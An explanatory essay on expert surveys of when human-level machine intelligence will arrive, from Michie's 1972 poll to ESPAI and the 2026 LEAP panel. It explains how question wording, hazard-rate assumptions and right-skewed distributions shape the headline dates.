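# Expert surveys on when machine intelligence will arrive: why the answers fall late and how to turn them into probabilities

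## What the surveys ask and what researchers have answered

Surveys of AI timelines ask people who work on artificial intelligence when machines will do all, or nearly all, human work at least as well as people. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, took such a poll in 1972, and other researchers have run many since, with varying respondents and definitions of the event. There is no established method for predicting when a new technology will arrive, so these surveys serve as one source of evidence, alongside trends in computer hardware, economic models and the odds on forecasting platforms.

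Two projects supply many of the recent figures. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, polling researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. For the newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record of forecasting world events.

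The most widely quoted survey result is usually a single year, such as 2047, which summarizes a spread of probabilities over many years.

### Reading a forecast

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks some machine is equally likely to arrive in any of ten years: 2030, 2032, 2034, 2037, 2040, 2045, 2052, 2065, 2085 and 2140. Each year has a 10% probability, so the chance that the machine has arrived is 10% by 2030, 30% by 2034, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2085. A graph of these running totals against the years is a cumulative distribution, a curve that never falls and that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then.

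The median is the year the curve reaches 50%, here 2040. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 10th percentile is 2030, when the curve reaches 10%, and the 90th is 2085. The 25th and 75th percentiles are called the lower and upper quartiles.

The example also has a right skew, or a long tail of late dates. The probability takes ten years to rise from 10% to 50% and another forty-five to reach 90%. The tail pulls the mean of the ten dates out to 2056, sixteen years past the median. If the forecaster moved the last date from 2140 to 2240, the mean would move ten years later and the median would stay the same. If a forecaster thinks the machine might never arrive, the curve levels off below 100% and the mean has no sensible value, but the median is still defined as long as the curve reaches 50%.

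A median gives little information about what a respondent expects in the near future. Two respondents can share a median of 2040 even if one of them puts no probability on the years before 2038. The early part of a respondent's probability curve shows what they think about the next decade.

### What counts as arrival

ESPAI respondents estimate when one of two events will happen. One is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions tell respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. They also tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption",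 so respondents estimate when machines could do the work, even if employers go on hiring people for years afterwards. Finally, respondents are to assume that no major disruption, such as a world war, interrupts scientific activity.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) is defined by occupations rather than tasks. An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. Respondents first estimate when four occupations will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become fully automatable and estimate a date for it, before giving a date for FAOL. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are similar, since a job is made up of tasks, yet respondents in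 2023 put them about 70 years apart. The wording of the questions may explain part of this gap.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, and each survey has its own threshold for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the eighth wave of LEAP, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. And running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. (A footnote to the same post has a shorter formula with a higher bar, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical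 work tasks.)

This AGI is an easier target than HLMI in some respects. It excludes physical work, so a system that cannot wire a house might still qualify, and the system can cost more than a human worker. It is harder in another respect, because the system must be for sale. The Institute also asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it does, rather than asking directly when AGI will exist. The panelists might not agree until some time after AGI exists, particularly if they argue about whether the conditions hold.

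### Two ways of asking for a date

ESPAI asks respondents for three points on a probability curve, in one of two formats, because a short online questionnaire can't collect the whole curve. For HLMI, the fixed-probabilities format asks how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years format asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Most other ESPAI fixed-years questions use 10, 20 and 50 years. The 40 in the HLMI question began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept it so that results would stay comparable, as they explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the journal report.

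Each respondent is randomly assigned one format for the whole survey, with half getting each. The format should make no difference to someone with a settled probability curve in mind, since a person who thinks the chance reaches 50% after 20 years should also answer "50%" when asked about the next 20 years.

The median answers for 2023, which AI Impacts lists on its page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), look like this before any curve-fitting or averaging:

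| The question names | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| a 10% chance | 5 years | 40 years |
| a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| a 90% chance | 50 years | 100 years |
| the next 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| the next 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| the next 40 years | 50% | – |
| the next 50 years | – | 10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a column may not match any one person's view. The top half of the HLMI column is skewed right, as in the earlier example, with 15 years between the 10% and 50% points and another 30 between the 50% and 90% points. The two question formats also produced different answers. Respondents asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while those asked for a probability gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

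The FAOL column is stranger. In the fixed-years format, at least half of respondents gave full automation no chance within ten years, and at least half gave it a chance of 10% or less within fifty. But in the other format, the median respondent gave it more than a 10% chance within fifty years and at least a 50% chance within seventy.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two more steps needed to turn such answers into a headline year. The first is to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points, and the second is to combine all the curves into one. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which skew right, and took the mean of the individual curves, giving the two formats equal weight. For HLMI, the resulting aggregate forecast reaches 50% in 2047, between the years that the raw medians imply, 2043 in one format and 2063 in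 the other. For FAOL, it reaches 50% in 2116, later than the 2093 that the fixed-probabilities answers alone would suggest.

### Results from 1972 to 2026

Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. They chose from a short list of time spans, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

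Forty years later the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups: participants in meetings on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in meetings on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. Müller and Bostrom also used the phrase "high-level machine intelligence", but they meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much weaker requirement than doing every task better and more cheaply. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a machine would exist by 2040.

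Both polls are old. Michie's respondents answered before personal computers were on sale, and Müller and Bostrom's answered about a decade before ChatGPT.

The ESPAI organisers chose whom to ask more systematically than earlier surveyors had. In 2016 they wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two large machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 people who had published at the same conferences the year before, and 524 took part. They asked when machines, taken together, would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts repeated ESPAI in 2022 and expanded it from two venues to six in 2023.

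| Survey | Population and sample | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Computing systems with intelligence at adult human level | Middle answer 50 years (2022) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 invited, from two kinds of AI meeting, the Greek AI association and the most-cited authors | A machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 (medians) |
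| ESPAI 2016 | 352 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | HLMI; FAOL | HLMI: 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061. FAOL: 10% by 2036, 50% by 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 invited authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Machines better than the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 50% by 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 (June–August) | 738 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | HLMI; FAOL | HLMI: 10% by 2029, 50% by 2060. FAOL: 10% by 2050, 50% by 2164 |
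| ESPAI 2023 (October) | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | HLMI; FAOL | HLMI: 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047. FAOL: 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| ESPAI 2024 (December) | 1,580 authors at top AI venues | Solution of a long-unsolved mathematics problem | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP wave 8, April–May 2026 | Expert panel; at least 264 experts and superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI, as LEAP defines it, exists | 80% before 2100; if so, quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 |

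The event changes from row to row, so the last column doesn't show a single trend. The ESPAI rows can be compared with some confidence, though, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical. Between 2016 and 2022, the median year for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. In that period, the time until a 50% chance of HLMI, measured from the survey date, fell from 37 years to 24.

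The 2016 aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and the 2023 forecast gave it the same chance by 2027. Researchers as a group had become slightly less inclined to expect HLMI very soon, even though the median date moved fourteen years earlier. The gap between the 10% and 50% dates shrank from 36 years to 20.

The FAOL date changed more, from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116. Fewer people answered that question, only 97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so its changes deserve less weight. Small revisions to the data also shift these dates. The 2016 FAOL date is 2138 in the preprint but 2136 in the journal report, and the 2022 HLMI median first appeared as 2059.

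The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but to keep the questionnaire short, the organisers gave most questions, including those on timing, to random subsets. The HLMI forecast is based on 1,714 answers and the FAOL forecast on 774. These answers varied enormously between respondents, though not all respondents seemed aware of it. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

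By September 2026, AI Impacts had published the results of its December 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The median respondent estimated that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd (2026) highlights this forecast in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writing that AI seems to have already solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

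The LEAP figures need one more piece of arithmetic before anyone sets them beside the others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 apply only if that happens. To get the plain probability for a year, one multiplies:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

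The same sum gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The probability reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or at about 2057 if it rises in a straight line between those years. This estimate is approximate because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers. Still, it means LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are less alike than they look, even apart from their different definitions. Superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

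Forecasts from outside the surveys, several of which Grace and colleagues collected, cover an even wider range. The median year on the forecasting platform Metaculus was 2039 in 2023 and had dropped to 2031 by 2025. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043. Explicit mathematical models gave medians from 2052 to beyond the year 3000, depending on what the modeller assumed drives progress. The HLMI median of 2047 is in line with the forecasts based on judgment, while the FAOL median of 2116 is later than all of them.

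### Who answers, and who does not

For the 2023 survey, the organisers collected about 21,800 names from papers published the previous year at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people. About 1,600 messages bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

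That response rate is fairly ordinary for a survey of this kind. One review that Grace and colleagues cite found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, with about 10% expected for mailing lists of more than 20,000. A comparable recent survey of AI researchers got 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

How many people answered matters less than whether they think differently from those who did not, a problem known as non-response bias. People with strong hopes or fears about AI might be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire about it. The organisers tried to limit this bias by keeping the invitation vague ("the future of AI progress", with no mention of risk), sending several reminders and paying respondents. An offer of $50 raised the response rate substantially in a pilot, so they extended it to everyone.

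They also have some evidence of how well this worked. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so few can have quit because the subject annoyed them. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so roughly that share at most came from the AI safety community.

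Two groups were under-represented. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they make up only around a tenth of the population, so the effect on the totals is small. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. Those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a perfectly representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier median than 2047.

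None of this can show what the 85% who did not respond think. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who did not take part because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such people make up about a tenth of non-respondents, but the organisers doubt that figure.

The 2023 sample seems broadly representative of people who publish at the main AI venues. Many of them are newcomers; the median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI. The sample leaves out engineers who build AI systems but had no paper at any of the six venues in 2022. The organisers also point out that the respondents are experts in AI who, as far as anyone knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so their median of 2050 is not a forecast by AI researchers alone.

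## How low odds for the next decade become a distant date

To turn a researcher's 10% chance of HLMI in the next ten years into a date, we need an assumption about the decades after that. The simplest is that HLMI has the same 10% chance of arriving in each later decade if it has not already arrived.

If HLMI has not yet arrived, each decade is assumed to have a 10% chance of bringing it. The chance that it has arrived is then 10% after one decade, 19% after two, 27% after three and 34% after four, and it passes 50% only in the seventh. Someone who doubts that HLMI will arrive in the next ten years therefore ends up with a median date more than 60 years away, even with no opinion about that later period.

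### A constant yearly chance

The hazard rate, h, is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If h never changes, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)^t. Since the event could come at any point in a year, it is neater to cut each year into n short steps, each with a chance of h/n. The chance of getting through all of them is then (1 − h/n)^(nt). As the steps get shorter this approaches exp(−ht), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The cumulative probability is what remains:

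P(by t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

For rates of a few percent, the yearly and continuous versions are almost the same. At 1% a year, both give a median of 69 years.

A 10% chance in ten years means that exp(−10h) = 0.9, so h = −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05% a year. The median is the time at which exp(−ht) falls to 0.5:

t = ln(2)/h = 0.693/0.0105 ≈ 66 years

For a forecast made in 2026, the curve reaches 50% in 2092. It takes 219 years to reach 90%, and the mean waiting time, 1/h, is 95 years.

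If the rate stays constant, a 20% chance of arrival in the first decade gives a median of 31 years, a 5% chance gives 135 years, and a 1% chance gives 690. Few people can tell whether they believe 1% or 5%, yet the choice moves the median by more than five centuries. Medians that far out are very weak evidence about the distant future, because nobody has grounds for assuming the rate will stay constant for 690 years.

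### The rates behind the 2023 answers

ESPAI's fixed-years answers give several points on the curve, so they show whether respondents had a constant rate in mind. Between any two points, the average rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two chances that the event has *not* happened, divided by the number of years between them. For HLMI between years 10 and 20, for example, that is ln(0.9/0.7)/10, or 2.5% a year. Applied to the median answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the formula gives these rates:

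| Event | Years after the 2023 survey | Chance it has not happened, at start and end | Average rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 0 to 10 | 100%, 90% | 1.1% |
| HLMI | 10 to 20 | 90%, 70% | 2.5% |
| HLMI | 20 to 40 | 70%, 50% | 1.7% |
| FAOL | 0 to 10 | 100%, 100% | 0% |
| FAOL | 10 to 20 | 100%, 98% | 0.20% |
| FAOL | 20 to 50 | 98%, 90% | 0.28% |

The HLMI rate more than doubles after the first decade, which is why the median is 40 years instead of 66. I would not rely on the apparent drop after that, because people answer in round numbers and each figure is a separate median. The rate would have stayed at 2.5% if the answer for year 40 had been 58% instead of 50%.

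The FAOL answers stop at 10%, so the median has to be extrapolated. If the last rate, 0.28% a year, continues, the probability that FAOL has not happened takes another 207 years to fall from 90% to 50%, which puts the median 257 years after the survey, in 2280. That figure is sensitive to the answer for year 50. If the median answer there had been 15%, the same calculation would have given 162 years. The other half of the respondents, who had to name a year, put the 50% point at 70 years. No respondent gave the 257-year figure, which comes from assuming that a very low rate never changes.

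The newer LEAP figures have a similar shape to the HLMI ones. If we include the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's results imply a rate of about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% from then until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century. These rates give no sign that experts expect a sudden jump at any particular date.

### What a rising or falling rate says

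If a forecaster assumes a constant rate, then after forty years without HLMI they would still expect as long a wait as at the start. That assumption suits a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying does not change with age, but it is strange for a research field, which presumably makes progress over forty years.

A rising rate fits the view that work accumulates. Machine intelligence may require several advances, such as cheaper computing or robots that can handle tools, and be unlikely to arrive until most of them are in place. A forecaster who thinks this way can give very low odds for the next ten years and still have a fairly early median, because low short-term odds lead to a distant date only if the rate stays low.

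A falling rate can mean that the forecaster expects effort to decline, for example because spending on computing cannot keep growing. It can also come from uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Suppose someone thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 5% a year (the problem is easy) or 0.5% a year (the problem is hard). The average rate at the start is 2.75%. After forty years without success, the easy hypothesis looks much less plausible, and the average has dropped to about 1.1%, even though neither of the two possible rates has changed. This person's median is 36 years away, but the 90% point is 322 years away. With a known rate of 2.75%, those figures would be 25 and 84 years.

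Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a forecasting model that Tom Davidson based on this kind of learning from failure. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A forecaster who starts with a loosely held estimate of 1 in 100 will cut it to 1 in 200 after a hundred years without AGI, while one who holds it more firmly will cut it only to 1 in 110. With the loosely held estimate, the chance of still having no AGI after n years is 99/(99 + n), so the chance of having it reaches 50% after 99 years and 90% after 891. If the yearly chance were fixed at 1 in 100, those points would come after 69 and 229 years.

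Davidson also considered what should count as a trial. When he assumed that each calendar year had the same chance of success, his central estimate for AGI by 2036, starting from the end of 2020, was 4%. When he assumed instead that each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system had the same chance, the estimate was 15%, because computing power had been growing so fast that each year held many trials. He gave weight to both of these and to a version based on researchers' working years, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100, which puts the median after 2100. As Epoch AI points out, the model ignores evidence about how close AI already is, which is a serious omission in 2026. Its estimates are best read as what someone should believe if they know how long the field has been trying and little else.

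### Why arrival dates stretch to the right

Even without any hazard rates, these forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates, because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but has no latest possible date. Someone whose best guess is 30 years from now can be at most 30 years too late, but could be centuries too early.

People are also often unsure of the order of magnitude. A forecaster with a median of 30 years might think that a factor of three either way is about the limit of what is plausible, which puts the 10th percentile at 10 years and the 90th at 90. The same factor is then an error of 20 years on the early side and 60 on the late side. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is 43 years. If the factor is ten instead, the percentiles are 3 and 300 years, and the mean rises to about 150 while the median stays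 at 30.

The chance of arrival within ten years also rises, from 10% to 27%, because wider uncertainty spreads probability in both directions and the earlier share has to fall within a few years. So wide uncertainty doesn't justify confidence that the event is far off, although people sometimes use it that way.

The same lopsidedness appears between respondents. In the 2012–13 poll reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median year for a 50% chance is 2040 and the mean is 2081. Müller and Bostrom explain that there can be outliers towards "later" but not towards "earlier". Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, and roughly 160 picked one for this question, so a single person switching from 2040 to 5000 would have moved the mean by about 18 years. The gap is smaller for the 10% year (median 2022, mean 2036) and much larger for the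 90% year (median 2075, mean 2183). These means even exclude the people who ticked "never", of whom there were 28 for the 90% question.

ESPAI's online form set no such ceiling in practice, so the mean answer can be absurdly large. The mean of the 2023 answers that Adamczewski lists for the year in which FAOL becomes 50% likely is about 784,000 years after the survey, while the median is 70 years.

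### Hanson's survey of subfields

The arithmetic so far starts from someone's odds for the future, but *AI Progress Estimate*, by the economist Robin Hanson, starts from past progress. Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in the summer of 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI. He guessed that in twenty years the field had come 5% to 10% of the way from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other people there who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

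Until 2017, he kept asking experts he met at conferences and workshops the same question. He wanted them to judge their field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, so that they wouldn't count only the areas that had done well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects the replies, and the table below shows some of them. The last column divides twenty years by the share covered, which gives the total time from the start of those twenty years if the pace never changes.

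| Respondent and year | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Total years at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 400 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 200 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 100 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 2,000 |
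| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 400 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 200 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 200 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years | 400 |

The typical answer of 5% to 10% implies a total of 200 to 400 years, including the twenty that have already passed. Hanson concluded that human level was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries. Some answers fell outside the typical range. Boi Faltings told him that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had already passed human level twenty years before, and Thore Husfeldt put progress on explanations that people can understand at under 0.5%.

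The sample is about fifteen people Hanson happened to meet. But the phrase "at current rates" is a bigger problem than the sample size.

### How much rests on a steady pace

Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years. At a steady pace, the other 95% will take 380 years. But if the pace has been doubling every ten years and continues to do so, the field covered about 1.7% in the first decade and 3.3% in the second, and will cover 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3% in the next four. Those four add up to 100%, slightly more than the 95% needed, so the field arrives after about 39 years, having covered more than half of the whole distance in the last ten.

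The following table gives the remaining years for other cases, again assuming the doubling was already under way during the twenty years the respondent has seen.

| Covered in the past 20 years | Steady pace | Pace doubles every 20 years | Every 10 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 113 | 62 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 68 | 39 | 21 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 | 30 | 16 |

At a steady pace, the answer depends entirely on whether the expert says 1% or 10%. But if the pace doubles every decade, the same tenfold difference only changes the answer from 62 years to 30, and the doubling time matters more than the percentage.

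A single speed-up shortens the wait much less. If the pace doubled once and then held, 380 years would become 190. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. How much such a speed-up changes an extrapolation like this one depends on whether further doublings follow.

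Hanson's respondents give some support to the steady reading. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts three who saw no change of pace, four who saw progress speeding up and two who saw it slowing down. The other six gave no answer or may not have been asked. If the pace had doubled from one decade to the next, most experts would presumably have noticed.

However, it is hard to see how current rates of progress could continue for 380 years. The computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years before 2012. Nineteen more such periods would multiply it by 10^57, which is physically impossible. Either progress will slow long before then because hardware does, or human-level ability will arrive after far less growth than a straight-line extrapolation requires. The second seems much more likely to me, because evolution produced human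 brains with a tiny fraction of those resources.

Larger samples also give much shorter times. The 2016 ESPAI asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. AI Impacts extrapolated 107 of the answers linearly and got a median of 36 years from 2020. The same calculation on Hanson's replies gives 372 years. An answer of 5% for the 20 years before 2012 implies 400 years in total, of which 28 had passed by 2020.

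Part of the difference is experience, since Hanson asked only people with twenty years in their field. The eight ESPAI respondents with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten years gave a median of 24. AI Impacts suggests that the veterans' average may include slow early years that newcomers never saw, or that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. The slow early years probably don't explain the whole gap. If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, someone with five years in the field has seen an average pace only about 1.6 times as fast as someone with twenty, but the two ESPAI groups' answers differ by a factor of six. One of those groups has only eight people, though, so a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

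### Whether there is a fraction to measure

The method works only if "5% of the way" has a clear meaning, and an example from Hanson's own post shows the difficulty. The most impressive demonstration he saw at the 2012 conference was a program that watched short videos and described them in sentences. Human judges found that 26.7% of its sentences were true and 7.9% described something salient in the video. The program was therefore about a quarter of the way to a perfect score on the first measure and less than a tenth on the second, and Hanson thought the field still had a long way to go. Neither score measures how much work remained, because the last few points on a test can be much harder to gain than the first, or much easier if one new method improves everything at once.

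*Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) gives possible reasons why this question produced estimates of centuries, while researchers who were asked directly for a date said thirty or forty years. One is that people asked for a date imagine the steps ahead and underestimate them, as they do with their own projects. A question about the past would avoid this error, so this explanation would favour Hanson's method. Another is that the fraction is too hard to estimate for the answers to mean anything. Respondents might also be thinking on an exponential scale, where growth by a constant percentage counts as steady, and so report no acceleration even as the yearly gains increase. In that case "5%, no acceleration" would be compatible with the short waits in the right-hand columns above.

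In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that if progress comes in small steps and nobody has a good sense of how close the goal is, there is little reason to think it is five years away rather than, say, half the total distance. If the research takes 200 years in all and researchers are equally likely to be anywhere in that period, the chance that they are in the last five years is 2.5%. But this calculation needs an estimate of the total time, and the only one available comes from the fractions. It also assumes that researchers near the end would see no signs that they were close.

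AI Impacts also assumed that AI as a whole reaches human level when the median subfield does. Grace and colleagues, who repeated the question in 2023, doubt that any share of subfields can be the right threshold. Some subfields are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and others are tasks, such as speech recognition. If one method succeeded well enough to automate every task, most other methods could remain far from human level forever without delaying human-level AI.

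They report the projection anyway, as a rough check. In 2023 the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years at a constant pace, or sooner if it kept speeding up, as most respondents said it had. The projection is fairly close to the 24 years from the direct questions about HLMI, but it comes from the same pool of researchers, many of them newcomers extrapolating from a very short period. It also does not explain why asking about occupations adds seventy years.

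## How the wording of the question moves the date

ESPAI's organisers assigned respondents at random to the HLMI question or the FAOL question. The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 must therefore come from the questions or from what surrounds them in the questionnaire, rather than from asking different kinds of researcher.

### Tasks and occupations

The two definitions share most of their wording. The main difference is that HLMI is about "every task" and FAOL about "any occupation".

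If a job is made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents put FAOL later, and they did the same for some individual jobs. In the 2023 forecasts that Grace and colleagues report, surgeons and AI researchers become automatable after HLMI arrives, although HLMI by definition covers the work of both.

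Asking about occupations rather than tasks produced later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the gap was much larger at the 50% point than at the 10% point. The date for a 50% chance was 77 years later in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The date for a 10% chance was 11, 21 and 10 years later.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They suggest several explanations, but the published ESPAI results do not include a test of any of them.

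One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers is that only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents could allow for wars or economic collapse. Judging by the raw medians, this appears to explain little of the gap. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50. If both groups were predicting the same event and differed only over disruption, the FAOL group would have to see at least an 80% chance of a disruption big enough to prevent it, since 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. It is hard to believe that the typical AI researcher is that pessimistic.

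The list of jobs seems a more likely explanation. FAOL respondents have just estimated dates for four occupations and for a fifth that they expect to be among the last automated. Since full automation requires automating every job, the list makes them think about the hardest case right before they answer. The most common write-ins for the fifth job were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). HLMI respondents get no such prompt, and some may picture a machine that is very good at most things rather than one that is better than people at everything.

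Answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) seem to follow the date for the hardest job. Among respondents who named years, the average 50% date, leaving out extreme answers, moved closer between 2022 and 2023 by about 12 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 32 years for the last occupation to be automated, and 38 years for FAOL. If FAOL respondents did have the hardest job in mind, they may have thought about the question more carefully, and the HLMI date of 2047 may be too early for machines that can do every task.

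But the list of occupations can't fully explain the later dates. Respondents estimate when surgeons and AI researchers will be automated before they have to think of a last occupation, and those dates are already later than the ones for HLMI.

People may also picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". A task sounds like something with a clear start and finish, such as reading a scan. A surgeon's job includes calming frightened patients and taking the blame when an operation goes wrong. Respondents who picture a whole person doing the job may find it harder to follow the instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If so, 2116 is partly a forecast of when society would let machines take over, which the definition excludes.

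AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to say aloud what they think each one means as they take the survey. This can catch misunderstandings, but to measure how many years each difference between the questions adds, the organisers would need to vary one thing at a time, for example by giving some HLMI respondents the list of jobs first and some FAOL respondents no list.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

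The choice between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats also matters, though less. For HLMI, the fitted forecast reaches 50% after 17 years (2040) when respondents are given a probability and asked for a year, and after 34 years (2057) when they are given a year and asked for a probability. The raw medians differ in the same direction, with a 50% chance within 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 30% in the fixed-years format. Fixed-years questions also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

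Adamczewski illustrates the effect with the job of retail salesperson. One group gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median answer was 50% for 2043 and 90% for 2073. The other group named the years in which the chance reaches 50% and 90%. About 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier for 50%, and more than 85% chose a year before 2073 for 90%. The first group's median answers would therefore have been among the more sceptical in the second group.

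An obvious possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to the numbers in the question. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that this is the range worth considering, and someone who sees 10%, 50% and 90% may assume that the event will become 90% likely at some point. The effect has limits, since the median respondent to the FAOL question gave 0%, 2% and 10% and did not spread the probabilities over the scale. Everyone in the fixed-years format saw the same years for a given milestone, so we can't tell from the surveys how they would have answered for 5, 15 and 30 years.

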